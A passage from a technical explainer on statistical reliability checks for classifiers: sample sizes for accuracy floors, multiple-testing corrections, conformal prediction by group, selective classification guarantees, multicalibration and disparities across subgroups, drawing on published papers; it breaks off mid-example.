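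For an 80% chance of showing that a category with 95% accuracy is above a 90% floor, the operator needs about 200 labelled examples in total. For the same chance of showing that a 5-point gap, between accuracies of 95% and 90%, is under a 10-point limit, the operator needs about 340 labelled examples in each subset.

Random samples make the gap even harder to measure, because they contain few uncertain inputs. The refund category's gap of 22 points has a margin of ±6, and almost all of that comes from its 200 uncertain messages. If the company had labelled only 100 messages, 20 of them uncertain, the margin would have been ±19. The model assigns confidence scores before labelling, so the company can choose to label more of the uncertain messages. If it used the same 1,000 labels on 280 certain and 720 uncertain messages, the margin would fall below ±4. It would then have to compute overall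 accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's true share of messages.

A separate floor on the uncertain subset avoids subtracting one accuracy from another, but it still needs uncertain examples. Suppose the floor is 82% and the true accuracy is 85%. The company needs roughly 1,000 uncertain examples to have an 80% chance that the lower bound on accuracy clears the floor. If it labels messages at random and a fifth of them are uncertain, it has to label roughly 5,000.

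### The largest gap among many categories

When an operator compares many categories, the largest measured gap is usually an overestimate, because it can come from a wide true gap, an unlucky sample, or both. If 20 categories all have a true gap of 10 points and 100 examples per subset, the largest measured gap will average about 18 points. With a limit of 15 points, two or three of the 20 would fail by chance.

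Gaps between categories have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarize how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. They divided 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, using between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became more numerous and smaller. In one scenario, the model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. By a normal approximation, the measured accuracies of the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 28 percentage points.

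The error can be calculated exactly for one of the six measures, the variance between groups. The expected variance of the measured accuracies equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups. An operator can estimate that average sampling variance and subtract it from the measured variance.

A common way to put an interval around the result is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original one, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. But each new sample contains the chance variation of the original plus its own. When Lum and colleagues bootstrapped the uncorrected variance in the scenarios where all groups were equally accurate, the 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the sampling variance once didn't help, but subtracting it twice, to allow for both sources of variation, raised the share of intervals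 containing the true value to over 99%. When the groups' accuracies differed, the share rose from 10–15% to 93–95%.

The correction can change the conclusion. One experiment used census records to train a model to predict which people earned more than $50,000, then compared its recall across races and age groups, some of which were tiny. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in recall, but the corrected ones included zero, so the data couldn't rule out equal recall. An operator relying on the uncorrected intervals might have retrained the model to fix a problem that may not exist, perhaps making it less accurate for everyone.

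### Checking many categories at once

A 95% lower bound is wrong up to 5% of the time for each category. If 20 categories all have a true accuracy exactly at the floor, one of them will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is as high as 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. Each of the 20 categories then gets a 99.75% lower bound, and the chance of wrongly approving any of them is at most 5%.

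Dividing the error probability by twenty only about doubles the zero-error sample, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of that probability. The sample rises from 59 to 117 for a 95% floor, and from 299 to 597 for a 99% floor. However, some small samples can no longer pass even without errors. For a 90% floor, 50 correct out of 50 is no longer enough.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show how much more data is needed when an operator also compares many versions of a system and corrects for those comparisons. They used conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible diagnoses, to choose actions for medical images, and tested how often patients with a serious disease would receive a harmful recommendation such as routine follow-up. In one skin-image dataset, the system made no such errors on 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Taken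 alone, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 6.9%, already above their 5% limit. But they were testing many candidate policies on several groups, and their correction, which implies about 1,350 tests, raised the figure to 21.6%. With that correction, a group would need 199 cases without an error to pass.

Bonferroni's method also doesn't account for overlap between categories. If a category for refund requests and one for requests from new customers share many messages, their estimates tend to err in the same direction, and a full correction for two separate tests is too strict. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for overlap with the bootstrap. They resample the validation data many times and record the largest deviation of any group's resampled result from its original one. They then use a high percentile of those maxima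 as the margin for every group, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. A refinement scales the deviations by group size so that the smallest groups don't force a wide margin on the rest.

In one of their simulations, they tried to certify that a model's average error was below a limit within overlapping ranges of the input. With 100 data points in total, the method certified 15% of the ranges where the error really was below the limit. It certified 41% with 400 points and 71% with 1,600. For a stricter limit, it certified 4% with 100 points and 57% with 1,600. The method's guarantee holds only for large samples, so an operator with small categories can't rely on the stated confidence level. In another simulation, the intended chance of issuing any false certificate was 10%, but the actual rate was between 14% and 17% for samples of 100 to 400.

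Cherian and Candès apply a stricter standard to certifying a group than to flagging it as a problem, because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. In an audit of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they limited that rate to 10% and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. In a reliability check, approving a category is like issuing a certificate, so it calls for the stricter standard, while the looser one suits a list of categories to investigate.

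*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces resampling with a calculation. For any proposed set of differences between groups and a target, the method finds the weights on the data points that make the sample match the proposal exactly while staying as close to equal as possible. A proposal that requires very uneven weights is implausible, and the chi-squared distribution sets the cutoff. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 data points, the method's 95% regions contained the true values 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version took about one second on a set of simulations that took 41 minutes with the bootstrap. The comparison left out the bootstrap's refinement for small groups, so it doesn't show how the methods compare when that refinement is used.

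The two methods roughly agree on COMPAS. Cherian and Candès found that "high risk" predictions were right more often for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, by at least 1.87 percentage points at 90% confidence. Tang and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.8 to 5.8 points at 95% confidence.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Tang and colleagues issue a certificate of fairness whenever their interval contains zero. This would work poorly as an approval rule, because a group with less data has a wider interval and so passes more easily. An approval rule should instead pass a category only if the whole interval lies within the limit.

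*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimist's and a pessimist's way of checking a group's accuracy against a floor. The optimist presumes that the model is good enough for every group and compares the floor with the upper end of each group's interval. The pessimist presumes the opposite and uses the lower end. If a model is right on 7 of 10 examples in a category, the paper's formula gives an interval from 46% to 94%, so the optimist would pass the category at a 90% floor.

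The optimist's rule also creates a bad incentive, because an operator who suspects that a category is weak can keep it approved by not collecting labels. When Himmelreich and colleagues tested the rule on benchmark datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise with more data, which would weaken this incentive. But they retrained the models on the larger samples, and the models improved. Extra validation labels don't improve a fixed model, so a company checking one still has the bad incentive.

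An earlier proposal by Kearns and colleagues has a related fault. It multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population always passes, even if the model is wrong about every member.

The paper's formula for the pessimist's rule, accuracy minus 1.64 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate in small samples. If the model gets 10 out of 10 right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100%, whereas the exact lower bound is 74%.

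### Borrowing strength from other categories

Many operators can't collect hundreds of labels for every category. Pooling is an alternative, in which the accuracy of the other categories informs the estimate for a small one. In the usual hierarchical model, true accuracies vary around a common mean, and the pooled estimate lies between the category's own result and that mean. The weight on the category's own result is

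τ² / (τ² + *se*²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between categories and *se* is the category's standard error. Suppose categories average 92% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model gets 49 of 50 right in one of them. Its own result gets a weight of 0.38, which gives an estimate of 94.3% and a probability of about 96% that true accuracy is above 90%. For a category with 45 of 50 right, that probability is about 70%.

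*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (Acharya and Yener, 2026) compares pooling with a strict lower bound as rules for admitting subgroups. It estimates how much clusters of patients would benefit from a change in health, such as lower blood glucose, so it bears on accuracy checks only by analogy. The pooling rule admitted a cluster if the probability of a positive benefit was at least 0.90. The other rule required a positive lower bound from the empirical Bernstein inequality, corrected for the number of clusters. The Bernstein rule admitted none of the four clusters in the glucose analysis and excluded at least one in the obesity analysis. In both analyses, pooling led to the same choices as using no check. The patients' true benefits are unknown, so these results show how cautious each rule is, but not which was right.

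Part of the Bernstein rule's caution comes from its formula. For scores between 0 and 1, it subtracts from the average

√[ 2*s*² ln(2*K*/δ)/*n* ] + 7 ln(2*K*/δ) / (3(*n* − 1))

where *s*² is the variance of the scores, *K* the number of groups and δ the permitted error probability. The second term doesn't depend on the scores. With 100 examples, four categories and δ = 0.05, it comes to 12 points, so a model that gets all 100 right has a lower bound of 88%. The Clopper–Pearson bound with the same correction is nearly 96%. Li and Yu found the same ordering for their 42 cancer cases, where the Bernstein formula gave an upper limit on the error rate of 62.0% instead of 21.6%. The Bernstein formula suits scores that take intermediate values, such as partial credit. For right-or-wrong predictions it wastes data.

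Pooling can have the opposite problem and pass a category that should fail, if that category is unlike the rest. Suppose accuracy averages 95% across categories, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The pooling model then gives a category with no labelled examples a 95% chance of exceeding 90% accuracy, which is enough to pass if the check requires a probability of 0.90. The precision of the incident labels that Lambros and Wilson checked varied far more than that, and averaging the good labels would not have revealed how poor the worst one was. Pooling is safer for similar categories, and an operator who uses it should still require a minimum number of examples from each category.

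### A third verdict for too little data

A pass-or-fail check doesn't distinguish a category with poor results from one with hardly any results. The operator should refer inputs from both for now, but the first may need a better model or a clearer definition, while the second needs more labels. Li and Yu's procedure separates such cases. It certifies a claim that the data support and refuses a claim about a subgroup when the data don't support it. If no policy can be certified overall, it reports the measured results, labelled as only descriptive.

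With a 5% limit on harmful recommendations, the procedure certified the overall claim for the skin images and for a set of chest X-rays, but not the claim about squamous cell carcinoma. With a 1% limit, it certified nothing. On the chest X-rays, the chosen policy had a measured error rate of 0.5% on test data, but the corrected upper bound from 366 serious cases was 4.69%.

*SFGA* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit numbers for a gate that decides whether a company should buy a dataset for training a language model. The gate uses estimates of the data's diversity, usefulness and redundancy. An estimate counts as decisive if it rests on at least 20 observations and its 95% interval is no more than 0.25 wide. It is borderline if the interval contains the threshold or the estimate is within 0.05 of it. The gate decides by itself only when at least two-thirds of the estimates are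 decisive, they all agree and none is borderline. Otherwise, it passes the case to a debate between language models.

An operator could adapt the rule to a single accuracy floor. With a 90% floor, and intervals from Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, it works out as follows:

| Correct predictions | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% | Not enough data: fewer than 20 examples |
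| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | Borderline: the interval contains the floor |
| 196 of 200 | 95% to 99% | Pass |
| 940 of 1,000 | 92% to 95% | Borderline: within 5 points of the floor |
| 150 of 200 | 69% to 80% | Fail |

The minimum of 20 examples does little to prevent wrong approvals here, since the interval can't clear a 90% floor with fewer than 35. It mainly keeps categories from being failed on too few examples. The borderline band has a larger effect. It refers the category with 940 of 1,000 right, even though that category's accuracy is almost certainly above 90%, and so effectively raises the floor from 90% to 95%. An operator who derived the floor from costs should narrow or drop the band and rely on the interval.

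Tian and colleagues tested their gate on 60 cases, made from 12 artificial datasets with known faults. It escalated 50 of them to debate. The gate decided 54 cases correctly, compared with 45 for statistics alone and 50 for sending every case to debate. The four-case lead over sending every case to debate is too small to establish much, and the benchmark didn't test whether the approved data would train a better model. Still, the high escalation rate suggests that "not enough data" could easily be the most common verdict in a reliability check with similar settings.

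A blocked category can be approved later, because people review every input in it and their decisions can serve as labels. A category with ten messages a day collects 59 examples in six days. But an operator who recalculates a 95% bound after every new label, and approves the category the first time it clears the floor, has many chances to approve it by luck. Given unlimited labels, a category whose true accuracy is exactly at the floor is certain to pass eventually. The operator can instead schedule a few checks in advance and divide the error probability among them. With four planned checks, passing a 95% floor requires 86 correct predictions in a row instead of 59.

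## Statistical guarantees for classes and overlapping groups

An accuracy floor tests a decision rule that the operator has already chosen. Other methods start from a permitted error rate and adjust the rule in each category until that rate holds. These methods offer different guarantees, and some guarantee less about the accuracy of automatic actions than they seem to.

### A separate cutoff for each predicted class

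Chow's single cutoff can fail when a model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose that "refund" predictions with a score of 0.95 are right 90% of the time, while "address change" predictions with a score of 0.90 are right 95% of the time. An operator with a 95% accuracy floor wants to act on the address changes and refer the refunds. No single cutoff can do this, because any cutoff low enough to admit a score of 0.90 also admits 0.95. The operator can do it with a separate cutoff for each class, set above 0.95 for refunds and at 0.90 for address changes.

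Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed class cutoffs in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They state that, for any referral rate, some set of class cutoffs is at least as accurate as a single cutoff. This is because an operator can always set all the class cutoffs to the same number. Finding better ones from limited data is harder. Their search starts with cutoffs that refer nothing, then repeatedly makes the increase that gains the most accuracy per extra referral, until it reaches the maximum referral rate.

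They tested the method on 5,820 pixels from images of English farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five types of land cover. Separate cutoffs gave higher accuracy than a single one at referral rates of up to 20%. But they chose the cutoffs on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favors the method with more cutoffs.

### Conformal prediction within groups and classes

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. That frequency is the conformal coverage. The basic method guarantees it only on average over all inputs. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, describe the usual way to extend it to groups, which is to repeat the procedure inside each one:

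1. Take *m* labelled examples from the group. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so that a high score means the model found the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of misses. This is the group's cutoff.
3. For a new input from the group, score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the cutoff.

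In an invented example, two groups have nine labelled messages each and the target is 80%. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8.

| Group | Scores of the true labels, sorted | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, **0.45**, 0.60 | 0.45 |
| New customers | 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.64, **0.70**, 0.90 | 0.70 |

Suppose the model gives a message a probability of 0.60 for "refund", 0.32 for "address change" and 0.08 for "complaint". The labels' scores are 0.40, 0.68 and 0.92. The set contains only "refund" if the sender is an existing customer, and both "refund" and "address change" if the sender is new.

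The guarantee holds because, if the new message comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. A single cutoff for all 18 examples would be 0.64, which covers all nine existing customers but only seven of the nine new ones.

The 80% coverage is an average over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. The coverage of a single conformal cutoff typically differs from that target by about 12 points with nine examples and by about 4 points with 100.

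Class-conditional conformal prediction applies the same steps to each true class. The true class of a new message is unknown, so the system compares each candidate label's score with the cutoff for that label. If the cutoff were 0.45 for refunds and 0.70 for address changes, the message above would get both labels. The method then guarantees that at least 80% of real address changes have "address change" in their set. This resembles recall, but a gate requires something closer to precision. If the operator groups messages by predicted class instead, the guarantee applies to the messages the model labels as refunds.

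Even then, conformal coverage isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose a system acts when the set has one label and refers the input otherwise, since it can't act on two labels. Out of 100 messages with 90% conformal coverage, 60 might get one label and 40 might get two. If all 40 larger sets contain the true label, the ten misses are all among the other 60, and the system is 83% accurate when it acts. With only two possible labels, returning both is the same as abstaining, as Casacuberta and Kanade (2025) point out in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*. A method that returned both labels for 90 inputs and a single wrong label for the other ten would have 90% conformal coverage, but all its automatic actions would be mistakes.

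### Controlling errors among accepted predictions

An operator whose system acts automatically on accepted predictions needs a guarantee about those predictions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for finding a confidence cutoff that provides one. The method sorts a labelled sample by confidence, tries a cutoff in the middle, and computes an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate above it. If the bound is under the target, the method tries a lower cutoff, and otherwise a higher one. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 steps, so each step gets a thirteenth of the permitted probability that any bound fails. The true error rate among accepted inputs then stays within the final bound with the stated probability.

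The guarantee holds for any score, calibrated or not, but a score that ranks errors poorly leaves fewer inputs to accept.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a model that classified 93.5% of them correctly. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%.

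These guarantees cover all accepted images together, so a class with many errors can still pass if the other classes have few enough. Running the method separately for each predicted class would address this, but it takes far more data. With nine search steps per class, each class would need at least 1,136 accepted predictions, all correct, to support the 1% target while keeping the overall chance of failure across the ten classes at 0.1%. The 5,000 images contain about 500 per class, so no cutoff could pass. If the operator relaxes both the target and the chance of failure to 5%, the minimum drops to 147.

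*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the idea to other error measures and to rules with several adjustable settings. For each candidate setting, the operator uses labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. A setting passes if the test rejects that hypothesis after a correction for the number of tests. The guarantee covers all passing settings at once, so the operator can choose among them using the same data. If none passes, the method returns no setting, which corresponds to blocking the category.

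The method can also enforce several limits together, such as an accuracy floor for each category, by accepting only settings that meet all of them. Suppose there are three predicted classes with ten candidate cutoffs each. The accuracy of accepted "refund" predictions depends only on the refund cutoff, so the operator can test the 30 cutoffs separately instead of testing all 1,000 combinations. With a Bonferroni correction and an overall error probability of 5%, a cutoff then needs at least 125 accepted predictions to pass a 95% floor, even if all of them are correct.

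Fixed sequence testing reduces this further. The operator decides the order of the cutoffs in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests them one at a time until one fails. The tests need no correction for the number of cutoffs, because approving any bad cutoff requires first approving the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with at most the permitted probability. With three such sequences, one per class, the minimum drops from 125 correct predictions to 80. However, a very strict first cutoff may accept too few examples to pass, which ends the sequence immediately. The operator can use unlabelled inputs to choose a starting cutoff that will accept enough examples.

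### False discoveries in a batch

*Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Conformal Labeling for operators who have a batch of inputs to label at once. The method controls the false discovery rate, which here means the expected share of wrong labels among those the system accepts.

The method runs the model on *n* labelled examples and picks out the *n*₀ that it gets wrong. Each item in a batch of *m* then gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those known errors on which the model was at least as confident as it is on the item. A small p-value means that the model is more confident than it was on almost all of its known errors. The method sorts the p-values and accepts the *j* smallest, using the largest *j* for which the *j*th p-value is at most

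α*j*(*n* + 1) / (*m*(*n*₀ + 1))

where α is the permitted false discovery rate. In effect, the rule estimates how many errors the batch contains above each possible cutoff. If 10 of 500 labelled examples are wrong and above a given cutoff, a batch of 1,000 should contain about 20 such errors. If 400 items in the batch are above the cutoff, about 5% of them should be wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested Conformal Labeling on medical exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-70B, which got 28.9% of them wrong. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, Conformal Labeling accepted 54.8% of the answers at an actual rate of 9.9%, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accepted 33.7% but gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits how often the error rate at the chosen cutoff may exceed the permitted rate. Conformal Labeling limits only the average over batches,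 so any particular batch can exceed the limit.

The average can mislead when a method rarely accepts anything, because an empty batch counts as having no errors. A method that accepted nothing in 19 batches and only wrong labels in the twentieth would have a false discovery rate of 5%. Something similar happened in a test of a version of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles with a 5% limit. The measured rate was 4.8%, but the method accepted only 0.02% of the answers, and the published figures imply that at least 30% of those were wrong.

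The limit also applies to the batch as a whole, so every prediction of a rare label can be wrong without breaching it. An operator who wants a limit for each label has to apply the method separately to each predicted class, which again leaves fewer examples for each one.

### How groups can pass while their intersections fail

The methods so far assume that the operator knows which groups to check. The accuracies below are invented, for a population with equal numbers of people in each of the four inner cells:

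| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| **White** | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| **Both races** | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model meets a 90% accuracy floor for men, women, Black people and white people, but is only 81% accurate for Black women and white men. Accuracy can be even lower for smaller intersections. If an intersection makes up a tenth of each larger group it belongs to, the model could be wrong about everyone in it while accuracy for those groups stays at 90%.

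In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example that involves decisions rather than accuracy. A classifier gives positive decisions only to Black men and white women, so each race and each sex receives them half the time. The researchers found less extreme versions of the problem when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

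The number of intersections grows quickly with the number of protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues count 2^*d* groups for *d* attributes, which is about 1,000 groups for 10 attributes and a million for 20. The data requirement grows much more slowly. A sample on the order of *d*/ε² is enough to estimate one average for every group to within ε, so going from 10 attributes to 20 only doubles the sample needed. Error rates for small groups can still be imprecise. If the average is a group's contribution to errors in the whole population, an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in that average becomes 10 points in the error rate of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

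Computation is the other obstacle. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation among a rich family of groups is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no fast method always works. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often find these violations. The researchers used simple regression to search for groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

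The operator still has to limit the family of groups. Any imperfect model has 0% accuracy on the group of inputs it gets wrong, so an accuracy floor for every possible group would block every such model.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, address the easier question of whether any poorly calibrated subgroup exists. They use part of the labelled data to train models that predict where a risk score is wrong, then sort the remaining cases by predicted error and add up the actual errors in that order. If the running total rises higher than chance would explain, they conclude that some subgroup has miscalibrated scores.

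With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the test showed that a model at a San Francisco hospital overestimated readmission risk for a small subgroup of patients, and that a classifier of toxic comments underestimated toxicity for a much wider range of comments. The number of contacts a patient had with the hospital helped identify those patients, and whether a comment concerned Black identities helped identify the affected comments. Like the optimist's rule, the test starts from the assumption that a model is reliable, so it is useful for finding faults but not for approving a model.

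### What multicalibration adds

Multicalibration is meant to correct the scores themselves. A model is multicalibrated for a chosen family of groups if its scores are calibrated within every group, including overlapping groups such as Black women and women over 60. Multiaccuracy is weaker, requiring only that the average score in each group match the group's actual rate.

The usual algorithm finds the group and score level with the largest error, shifts the scores there, and repeats until no large error remains. In Gupta and Ramdas's two-disease example, calibrating within each predicted disease would change the scores from 0.6 to 0.2 for one disease and 1.0 for the other, so a single cutoff could separate the reliable predictions from the unreliable ones. The main benefit for a reliability check is that an operator can apply Chow's rule with one cutoff even when a person belongs to several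 groups.

But calibrated scores needn't be informative. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.6 is multicalibrated if the true rate is 60% in every group, but that score is too low to act on under a 95% floor. Casacuberta and Kanade point out that, in general, multicalibration implies nothing about accuracy.

They propose an algorithm that starts from scores that are calibrated overall and multiaccurate for a suitable family, and abstains unless the score is very close to 0 or 1. They prove that it makes few errors overall and abstains in each group about as rarely as the best comparable rule designed for that group alone. This addresses the risk that a system achieves high accuracy by abstaining on nearly everyone in a difficult group.

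The guarantee for a group weakens as the group gets smaller. If ε is the permitted error rate and *q* is the group's share of the population, conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − ε/*q* within the group. With ε at 1%, the guaranteed coverage is 90% for a group that makes up 10% of the population and zero for one that makes up 1%.

Multicalibration also requires a lot of data. Feng and colleagues note that methods for finding or correcting miscalibrated subgroups typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of examples before their guarantees apply. O'Neill and Costello add in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) that the developers of one leading tool tested it with at most three attributes, which gave 14 to 28 intersections.

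When O'Neill and Costello applied this tool to a bank's marketing records, its predictions were right for 69% of the customers they compared, while an ordinary decision tree reached 91%. In one group of 737 customers with identical records, only five had bought the product, yet the tool's scores led to a prediction that all 737 would. The cutoff probably explains part of this result, because O'Neill and Costello counted a prediction as positive whenever the score exceeded the overall purchase rate, which is far below one half. Still, the result shows that an operator needs to check the accuracy of the final decisions as well as the calibration of the scores.

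### Guarantees for individual inputs

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved in 2021 that, without assumptions about the data, no non-trivial procedure can guarantee the same conformal coverage for every input, as Feng and colleagues summarize the result. A guarantee for each person or message would be ideal because no one would need to choose groups.

The reason is that a labelled sample usually contains no message identical to the new one, so the data can't rule out that the new message is an exception to every pattern in the sample. A method that must be safe even in that case has to return nearly every label. Assuming, for example, that similar messages have similar labels can avoid this, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

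Small groups cause a milder version of the same problem. For 90% conformal coverage, a group needs at least nine examples. With fewer, the rank in step 2 exceeds the number of examples, so the method has no valid cutoff and returns every label. The minimum is 19 examples for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. Small groups are often minorities. In a widely used set of US census records, O'Neill and Costello sorted people into groups with identical values on ten attributes. Of the non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people.

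Zhong and colleagues look for a compromise between one cutoff for everyone and a separate cutoff for each small group. Their method, stochastic grouping, learns a few typical distributions of the nonconformity scores from step 1 and represents each input as a weighted mixture of them. One patient's mixture might be 70% the first distribution and 30% the second. The method converts each patient's score to a percentile of that patient's mixture, then applies a single conformal cutoff to the percentiles. It thus pools data from patients with similar patterns of error, even across demographic groups, and doesn't need group labels.

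The researchers set a 90% target and ran each method 20 times on four datasets. The table gives the average distance between a group's conformal coverage and the target, and the average number of labels per set.

| Dataset | One cutoff for everyone | Protecting all attributes jointly | Stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic heart diagnoses | 14.5 points, 2.31 labels | 6.0 points, 3.34 labels | 4.2 points, 2.23 labels |
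| Nursery school applications | 20.4 points, 2.17 labels | 15.5 points, 2.85 labels | 11.8 points, 1.09 labels |
| Hospital records | 27.1 points, 1.23 labels | 19.7 points, 2.80 labels | 0.8 points, 1.11 labels |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 points, 2.89 labels | 11.6 points, 3.87 labels | 6.2 points, 2.22 labels |

Protecting every combination of attributes led to very large sets. On the tissue images, the average set contained 3.87 of the four possible diagnoses, which would mean referring almost every case. Stochastic grouping came closer to the target with smaller sets, although a method that learns explicit groups did slightly better on the hospital records, at a distance of 0.5 points from the target. This distance counts excess coverage as well as shortfalls, so part of the joint method's poor result comes from covering some groups too often.

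Stochastic grouping guarantees only the overall 90% coverage, so these improvements for groups are empirical. Another theorem bounds a group's shortfall by how much its percentiles differ from everyone else's, but an operator needs labelled examples from the group to estimate that difference. The shortfall can be large. In the nursery results, conformal coverage was an average of 11.8 points away from the 90% target. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, some groups must have had coverage of about 78% or less.

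O'Neill and Costello use only categorical data, in which many people can have identical records. Their classifier gives the same prediction to everyone with the same record, and abstains when the data make both "all positive" and "all negative" implausible for that group. If 51 of 100 identical people have the outcome, it abstains. If 3 of 6 have it, both predictions remain plausible, and the classifier chooses one that fits the evidence from broader groups. It may therefore make a prediction for a tiny group with almost no evidence, whereas a reliability check would refer those inputs until the operator has more labels.

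The classifier's predictions are reportedly statistically consistent with the data for every group and subgroup, and more accurate than those of three standard alternatives on the cases where it predicts. It abstained for 50.4% of people in the census data, 9.6% of defendants in COMPAS and 11.3% of the bank's customers. On the remaining COMPAS cases, it was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best alternative.

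Consistency is a much weaker requirement than an accuracy floor. In one census group of 103 women, 34 had high incomes, and any prediction of between 2 and 67 high earners counted as consistent. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because O'Neill and Costello tested the classifier on the records they built it from. COMPAS has 5,388 records but 1,485 distinct combinations of attributes, an average of fewer than four people per combination, so a method that makes a separate prediction for each combination can fit many individual outcomes. The alternatives were trained on about 80% of the records they were tested on, but they rely on broader patterns. O'Neill and Costello leave a test on held-out records to future work, and until someone runs one, the nine-point lead is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on new defendants.

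## Benchmark and clinical-image experiments on confidence and subgroup accuracy

Selective use, in which a system acts on confident predictions and refers the rest, relies on confident predictions being more accurate than uncertain ones. This is usually true of a model's predictions overall, but it can be false within a single group, and a rise in average accuracy can hide that.

### Accuracy by group as the cutoff rises

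Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) ran the main experiment, reported in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard models on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the correct label. In celebrity photographs, for instance, blond hair is more common among women, so a model can use gender as a clue to hair color. The researchers grouped examples by their combination of label and feature, such as blond men, then raised a single confidence cutoff for all groups and tracked accuracy in each. The models never received the group as an input.

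Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy in the weakest group often did not:

| Dataset | Task | Weakest group | Its accuracy as the cutoff rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Blond men | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Patients with fluid but no support device | Mixed |
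| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Unrelated pairs with words such as "never" | Rose slowly |

On the three mixed datasets, accuracy in the weakest group rose by no more than 10 points until so few predictions remained that the estimates were noisy, according to the researchers' account for the Stanford AI Lab. On MultiNLI, a cutoff that kept half of all sentence pairs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the second weakest, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. A second confidence measure, based on how much a prediction varies when parts of the network switch off at random, gave similar but slightly worse results.

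This is surprising, because a weak group has a larger share of errors to remove. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 inputs in a weak group and on 840 of 900 others. A confidence cutoff keeps 80% of the correct predictions and 20% of the errors overall. If those rates were the same in both groups, the weak group would keep 48 correct predictions and 8 errors, raising its accuracy to 86%. The others would reach 98%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 33 points to 12. Jones and colleagues used this neutral outcome as a benchmark, and the real models fell well short of it on the weakest groups.

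### Why referral can lower accuracy

The explanation uses the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For two labels, the researchers define confidence as

½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability the model gives to its predicted label. Confidence is 0 when *p* is 50% and 1 when *p* is about 88%. With a cutoff of *t*, the system refers every input whose margin lies between −*t* and *t*. Accuracy on the rest is the share of margins above *t* divided by the combined share above *t* and below −*t*.

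Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 1:

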